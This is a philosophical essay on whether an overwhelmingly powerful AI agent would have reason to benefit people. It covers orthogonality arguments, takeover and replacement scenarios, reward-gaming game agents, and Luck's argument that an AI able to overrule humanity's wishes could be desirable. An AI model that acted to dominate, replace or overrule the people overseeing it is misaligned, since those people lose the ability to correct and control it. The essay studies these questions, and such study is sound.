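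One of the OpenLife agents has composed more than a thousand pieces of music without anyone assigning it the task. Even if it really wanted to write them, that wouldn't make any of them worth hearing.

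## Whether a dominant agent has reasons to act and to benefit others

Nobody knows whether today's AI agents want anything, but we can still ask what an agent with overwhelming power would have reason to do. Philosophers answer differently because they disagree about whether an agent's reasons depend on what it wants.

### Williams and the indifferent ruler

The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought that an agent's reasons depend on the motivations he already has. In *Internal and external reasons*, he ties them to the agent's "subjective motivational set", which includes his projects, loyalties and patterns of feeling as well as his desires. He later wrote that someone has a reason to do something only if there is a sound deliberative route to doing it from his existing motivations.

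Deliberation can correct mistakes. If I want gin and the bottle in front of me contains petrol, I have no reason to drink from it, even though I think I do. Williams also allowed that people can have reasons they haven't noticed because they haven't used their imaginations. Suppose a king has never thought about what hunger is like, but would start to care if he pictured it properly. He already has a reason to send grain to a starving village, even though he doesn't yet care.

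On this view, a lone agent has reasons as long as it wants something it can get alone. If it is curious about the tides, it has a reason to look at them. If it wants company and can create other minds, it has a reason to create some. An agent that wants nothing, and would still want nothing however long it thought, has no reasons, whether it is alone or among others.

A dominant agent has a reason to benefit others only if something it already cares about would lead it to do so. Simonides could appeal to Hiero's wish for love and his fear of assassins. A tyrant with neither motive would have a reason to benefit his subjects only if thinking about them would lead him to care about them.

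Williams discussed a man who is cruel to his wife and whom no amount of careful thought would change. Williams was willing to call the man selfish and brutal, but not to say the man has a reason to be kinder. Most people find this hard to accept, because the wife's misery seems an excellent reason. Williams could answer that telling the husband he has a reason wouldn't stop him, and that we can still condemn him and protect his wife. But nobody can protect people from a dominant agent, so we could only condemn it.

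Philosophers also disagree about what Williams's argument was. *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* lists the weaknesses of four common readings of his argument and proposes another meant to avoid them.

### Korsgaard on valuing oneself and others

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bernard Williams (1998) contrasts him with Kant, who thought that knowing an act is right gives someone a reason to do it, regardless of what they want. Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity* (1992) defends a version of Kant's view by asking what an agent must value to act at all.

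People can step back from an impulse and ask whether to follow it, so they need reasons. Korsgaard thinks people get these reasons from descriptions of themselves that they value. For example, a nurse stays with a patient all night because being a nurse matters to her. She could give up nursing, but she couldn't give up all the descriptions she values, because she would then have no reasons and couldn't act. She needs reasons because she is reflective, and Korsgaard calls this reflective nature her humanity. In a passage that Philosophy News reprints, Korsgaard concludes that "you must value your own humanity if you are to act at all."

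A machine or a god could have humanity in this sense. A lone agent that reflects on what to do would have to value itself, and so would have reason to look after itself. Korsgaard, in *Valuing Our Humanity*, says that when we treat what is good for us as good absolutely, we express the value we necessarily place on ourselves. If she is right, the castaway's fire is worth having because he matters, even with no one else around.

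Korsgaard needs a further step to extend her argument to other people. She argues that reasons are public by nature, borrowing from Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there can't be a language that only one person could understand. She thinks there also can't be a reason that others couldn't share, so if my humanity gives me reasons, yours gives me reasons too. This would apply to a dominant agent as much as to anyone.

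Understanding someone's reason is different from having it. To play well, a chess player needs to see that her exposed king gives her opponent a reason to attack, but she has no reason to help him. A dominant agent might understand everyone's reasons in the same way, as facts about what they will try next.

*An Adam Smithian Account of Humanity* acknowledges that critics have repeatedly attacked this step, and tries to replace it with one based on Adam Smith's moral philosophy. It argues that if I value my own perspective and the reasons I have from it, I must value yours too. This defence is sentimentalist (it bases morality on feelings such as sympathy), so it is unclear whether it would apply to an agent without such feelings.

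If Korsgaard's argument works, it gives a dominant agent a reason to respect everyone else. Like Kant's duty to be beneficent, this reason doesn't depend on the agent's power being worthless without other people.

### Parfit, Scanlon and reasons that don't depend on wanting

Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon thought facts about what is good or bad can give us reasons regardless of what we want. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. He knows the agony will hurt just as much on a Tuesday, and he will hate it when it comes. His choice seems irrational, which suggests future agony gives him a reason to avoid it even though he doesn't care about it now.

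That agony is his own, so we need a further argument to show that other people's agony gives him reasons too. But once we accept that he can have a reason he doesn't care about, it is harder to insist that a starving village gives an indifferent king no reason to send grain.

If Parfit and Scanlon are right, a lone agent has reason to avoid pain, and perhaps to understand the universe, even if it wants neither. On their view, a dominant agent also has reason to feed the village, even if nothing could make it care. It may have far more reasons to help than we do, because it can do much more.

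The hardest part of defending this view is explaining what an agent that ignores such reasons gets wrong. Suppose two supreme agents know every scientific and psychological fact about the village, including how hunger feels, and make no logical mistakes. One takes the hunger as a reason to send food and the other doesn't. A follower of Parfit can say that the second agent fails to see the reason, but a follower of Williams will reply that this only repeats the claim in dispute.

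Parfit and Scanlon both compared truths about reasons to truths of mathematics, which we can know although we can't see or touch them. The comparison helps explain how such truths could exist, but not how to convince the second agent. The first agent could prove to the second that there are infinitely many prime numbers, but nobody has a comparable proof about the village.

### Knowing what is good and not acting on it

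Even if Parfit and Scanlon are right that a dominant agent has reason to help people, it might not do so. People who find the four-step argument reassuring usually assume that it would, and some claim this about superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human.

*The Superwisdom Thesis*, by the inventor Max Abecassis with the language model Claude Sonnet 4, argues that intelligence is largely the ability to tell better from worse. An AI needs this ability to redesign itself, and Abecassis thinks that an AI that had it for engineering would also have it for ethics. Such an AI would recognise that living things, including people, embody billions of years of successful problem-solving. Destroying them would contradict what it recognised, so it would preserve them.

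He knows he has to show how recognising value leads to acting on it. His example is the sphere, which encloses the most volume for its surface area. He says an AI that recognises this also recognises that other shapes are suboptimal, and that logic then compels it to prefer the sphere. But a sphere is best only if you want a lot of volume and little surface. Someone designing a car radiator wants as much surface as possible, so for her the sphere is the worst shape. People who know the same geometry can choose different shapes because they want different things, and understanding geometry better wouldn't change that.

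Abecassis's argument about self-improvement is better. An agent that rewrites its own mind has to judge which changes are improvements, and he thinks it would eventually judge its goals too and drop any that were arbitrary. People sometimes give up goals this way. But the agent needs a standard to judge by, and if that standard is how many paperclips will result, it has the reason Bostrom described for keeping its goal.

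In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung uses this reasoning to defend Bostrom's thesis that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal. He grants that a superintelligence might be the best moral philosopher ever, but thinks it might still not care about doing what it knew to be right. It could reconsider its goals but would have no motive to change them.

Dung considers the objection that humans do revise their goals. He first suggests that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This isn't very convincing, since a monk who loses his faith and leaves the monastery has changed something more important to him than how he satisfies those drives.

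Dung's other reply is that AI systems may differ from humans. Engineers train many of them by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to score highly under a rule they supply. Almost any rule can be used, including a pointless one. Systems trained on video games have learned to move in circles forever because doing so earned points. Dung leaves open whether a system could acquire the much broader abilities of a superintelligence under just any rule.

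That open question matters because the philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, suspects that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what is ethically relevant depend on each other, and he points to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. Dung replies that an agent can understand morality without caring about it, as a good con man understands what will hurt his victims. But if the two kinds of learning are connected closely enough, a very intelligent system might usually come to care about morality. Railton doesn't claim that it would have to, and we shouldn't rely on his guess to protect us from a dominant agent.

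Olle Häggström, who also writes about AI risk, has described a shorter argument that a superintelligence would behave well. Suppose that there are objective moral truths, that they are knowable, and that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without being motivated to do it. A superintelligence would then know these truths and be motivated to act on them. Many specialists in the foundations of ethics accept or lean towards two of these assumptions. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% did so for objective moral truths and about 41% for the link between judgement and motivation.

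Dung answers that the link only tells us what to count as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine says that killing is wrong while turning everyone into paperclips, philosophers who accept the link will conclude that it didn't mean what it said, which Dung calls "not comforting."

Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, considered three ways in which greater intelligence might make an agent kinder. It might find kindness useful, have a lasting disposition to be kind, or value human welfare for its own sake. They judged each either insufficient or unlikely unless designers deliberately arranged for it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that philosophers still dispute whether sufficiently intelligent beings would reach the same moral conclusions.

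### Others who could be replaced

Even if the agent acts on a reason to have others around, it could replace its current beneficiaries with new ones that take fewer resources to keep or are easier to please. Hiero's need for subjects likewise protected hardly any individual subject.

Abecassis's hopeful account of superintelligence offers people now alive less than it seems to. He expects a superintelligence to preserve humanity in isolated, self-sustaining societies, such as villages of 500 to 5,000 people or networks of up to 100,000. He thinks a population of eight billion makes a properly human life impossible, and expects it to shrink through economic change, lower birth rates and voluntary migration to the new communities. He doesn't propose killing anyone, but his superintelligence values a way of life, which a tiny fraction of the present population would be enough to preserve.

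*Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives a much bleaker answer. It is an online supplement to a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence would kill everyone. They think a superintelligence probably wouldn't be fascinated by anything, because it could learn about the world without feeling curious. Even if it did want interesting minds to study, it could almost always use the available matter and energy to make more interesting ones than humans.

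This is a strong objection to the hope that a superintelligence will keep us for entertainment, but it is weaker if the agent is interested in us in particular. A historian of Rome doesn't want to replace the Forum with a more interesting city that she has made up. But she can study the Romans although they are all dead, so an agent's interest in us need not keep us alive. *If Anyone Builds It* also considers an AI that values us as historical relics, and suggests that it might keep a digital record of us, or our brains in amber.

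People are safe from replacement only if the agent cares about them as individuals. Hiero wanted Dailochus in particular, and another handsome young man would not have satisfied him. A dominant agent that loved someone in this way would have a reason to keep that person alive, but it is unlikely to love all eight billion people this way.

Kant gives a reason not to treat people as replaceable that doesn't depend on loving them. He held that a thing with a price can be exchanged for something of equal value, but a person has dignity and so has no equivalent. If Korsgaard can show that a dominant agent must value everyone's humanity, the agent can't make up for killing one person by creating another. The value-based view of reasons doesn't settle whether people are replaceable, because it leaves open whether the good consists of particular people or of happy lives, whoever lives them.

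### Whether possible people give anyone a reason to create them

Many people think we have a strong reason not to create someone who would be miserable, but no reason to create someone just because they would be happy. Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry. For example, a couple who know that any child of theirs would live in constant pain have a reason not to conceive, but a couple who could have a happy child don't seem to wrong anybody by choosing not to.

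If the asymmetry is correct, a lone agent has no reason to create others for their own sake. It might create them because it is lonely or likes variety, but it can't say that merely possible people need its help. It does have a reason not to create people it would treat badly.

The asymmetry also protects people who already exist. Suppose a dominant agent rules an island that can support 100 people, each with 50 units of happiness still to come. It could kill them painlessly and use the land to support 200 new creatures with 60 units each. If only total happiness matters, it should kill them, because 12,000 is more than 5,000. If the asymmetry is correct, the new creatures' happiness gives the agent no reason to create them, so it can't use that happiness to justify the killing.

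The argument that possible happiness gives a lone agent reason to create beneficiaries faces a difficulty, because the same consideration would give a dominant agent some reason to replace the people who already exist.

Mawson's distinction between kinds of reasons protects the islanders better than counting possible happiness for less. If possible happiness gives only a justifying reason, and harm to someone gives a requiring reason against causing it, no number of happy newcomers can outweigh the harm of killing the islanders. If possible happiness instead counts for a tenth as much, the 200 new creatures are worth only 1,200, and the islanders are safe. But if the agent finds a way to feed 1,000 of the creatures, they will be worth 6,000, and the islanders will be in danger again.

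The asymmetry is also hard to explain. One explanation is that a miserable person exists and has something to complain about, while people who were never created aren't missing anything. But this doesn't explain why, if the agent is going to create one person, most of us think it should choose someone whose life would be wonderful over someone else whose life would be barely worth living. The second person couldn't complain about being created, since otherwise they wouldn't have existed.

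The protection also covers only people who exist. Suppose the agent makes life so pleasant that people stop having children, and the last of them dies happily of old age. The agent has harmed none of them, and the asymmetry gives it no reason to create more people. It might still regret the end of humanity, as we might regret the extinction of tigers, but not because of the good it could have done for people who were never born.

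### A kind master

A dominant agent might have none of these faults. It might treat everyone now alive extremely well and never think of replacing them. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that we should still not want to live under it. He starts from AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that, if we are lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets.

Sparrow relies on Philip Pettit, a political philosopher in the republican tradition, which holds that a person isn't free if she lives under someone who could interfere with her whenever he liked, even if nobody does. Pettit says that someone dominates you to the extent that he can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices you are in a position to make. His example, which the philosopher Morgan Luck repeats in his reply to Sparrow, is a horse whose rider lets it go where it pleases. The horse isn't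 free, because the rider still holds the reins.

Pettit calls interference arbitrary when nothing forces whoever interferes to follow the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. A tax interferes with citizens' choices, but it doesn't dominate citizens if they can challenge it in public and remove the government that imposed it.

Sparrow argues that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us even if it interfered only for our own good, because a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Sparrow thinks it would be better if the superintelligence asked what we want and carried out our decisions, but that this still wouldn't be enough, because a government has to be "hostage to reason". It must listen to its citizens, and they must be able to stop it if it fails to convince them. The ultimate check on a government is that its citizens can overthrow it, and nobody could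 overthrow a superintelligence.

Sparrow admits that an AI that would never want to act against us tests the limits of republican intuitions. He still thinks it would dominate us, because it could harm us if it wanted to. Only an AI that was unable to act against our interests would leave us free, and he doubts that something with such limits on its desires would count as an agent. Making its desires unchangeable would also be dangerous if it had misunderstood our interests.

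Pettit's test for domination is whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow thinks people living under a superintelligence would fail this test. They would try to please the AI, as dogs and cats try to please their owners, in case it turned against them. Hiero's subjects behaved similarly. If the AI were reliably kind, people might eventually relax, but Sparrow would say they were still its pets.

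### Luck's defence of being dominated

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, objects that Sparrow's argument would also apply to God. A perfectly good God could interfere in our choices whenever he liked, and we couldn't overthrow him or look him in the eye as equals. If we shouldn't want a friendly superintelligence to exist because it would dominate us, we shouldn't want God to exist either. Luck expects many people to find this hard to accept, including some who don't believe in God but would be glad if he existed.

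He also doubts that limits on an agent's desires would stop it from being an agent. Most of us couldn't make ourselves want to torture a child for fun, but we are still agents.

Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us, but denies that this must be bad. He asks us to compare two futures. In both, humanity becomes rich, decadent and fearful, and decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. In the first, our AI can't act against our interests, and we destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against our interests when it is right to do so, and it stops us. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better. He concludes that we should want as much freedom as we can have while someone is still able to stop us for the right reasons. Huw Price and Karina Vold similarly observe, in an essay for the University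 of Cambridge, that losing the freedom to behave badly isn't always a bad thing.

The example is convincing about the aliens, but they are the ones who benefit when the AI steps in. Luck admits that this doesn't make the humans any freer. He and Sparrow agree that kind treatment doesn't make people free, but they disagree about how much people's freedom is worth.

The example also doesn't show that we need an agent nobody can overrule. A constitutional court can block a government's war even though voters could, with enough time and effort, change the constitution. An AI with that sort of power might stop the attack on the aliens without being our master. Luck could reply that if humanity were determined enough, it would change the constitution and attack anyway. But we would give up a great deal of freedom to guard against that possibility.

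Luck also compares a dominant agent to a parent. He cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that we couldn't stop parents from dominating their children without depriving the children of care and intimacy, which matter more. Luck grants that adults aren't vulnerable in the way children are. There are two further differences. Children eventually outgrow their parents' power, whereas people would never catch up with a dominant agent. A court can also take children away from a parent who abuses them, but no court would have power over a dominant agent.

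Luck isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate us. Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, think his approach is highly problematic if we understand how such an AI works, and even more so if we don't. Understanding matters because defining a machine as perfectly good, as Luck defines God, wouldn't make it so, and people who couldn't follow its reasoning would find it hard to tell whether its interference was rightful.

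If Pettit is right about freedom, a dominant agent can't make its subjects free while it remains dominant. To free them, it would have to give them the means to stop it and then accept the results. It might do this because it respected them, or because it thought their freedom was good for them. But if it was kind to them only to keep its power worth having, it would have no reason to give that power up.
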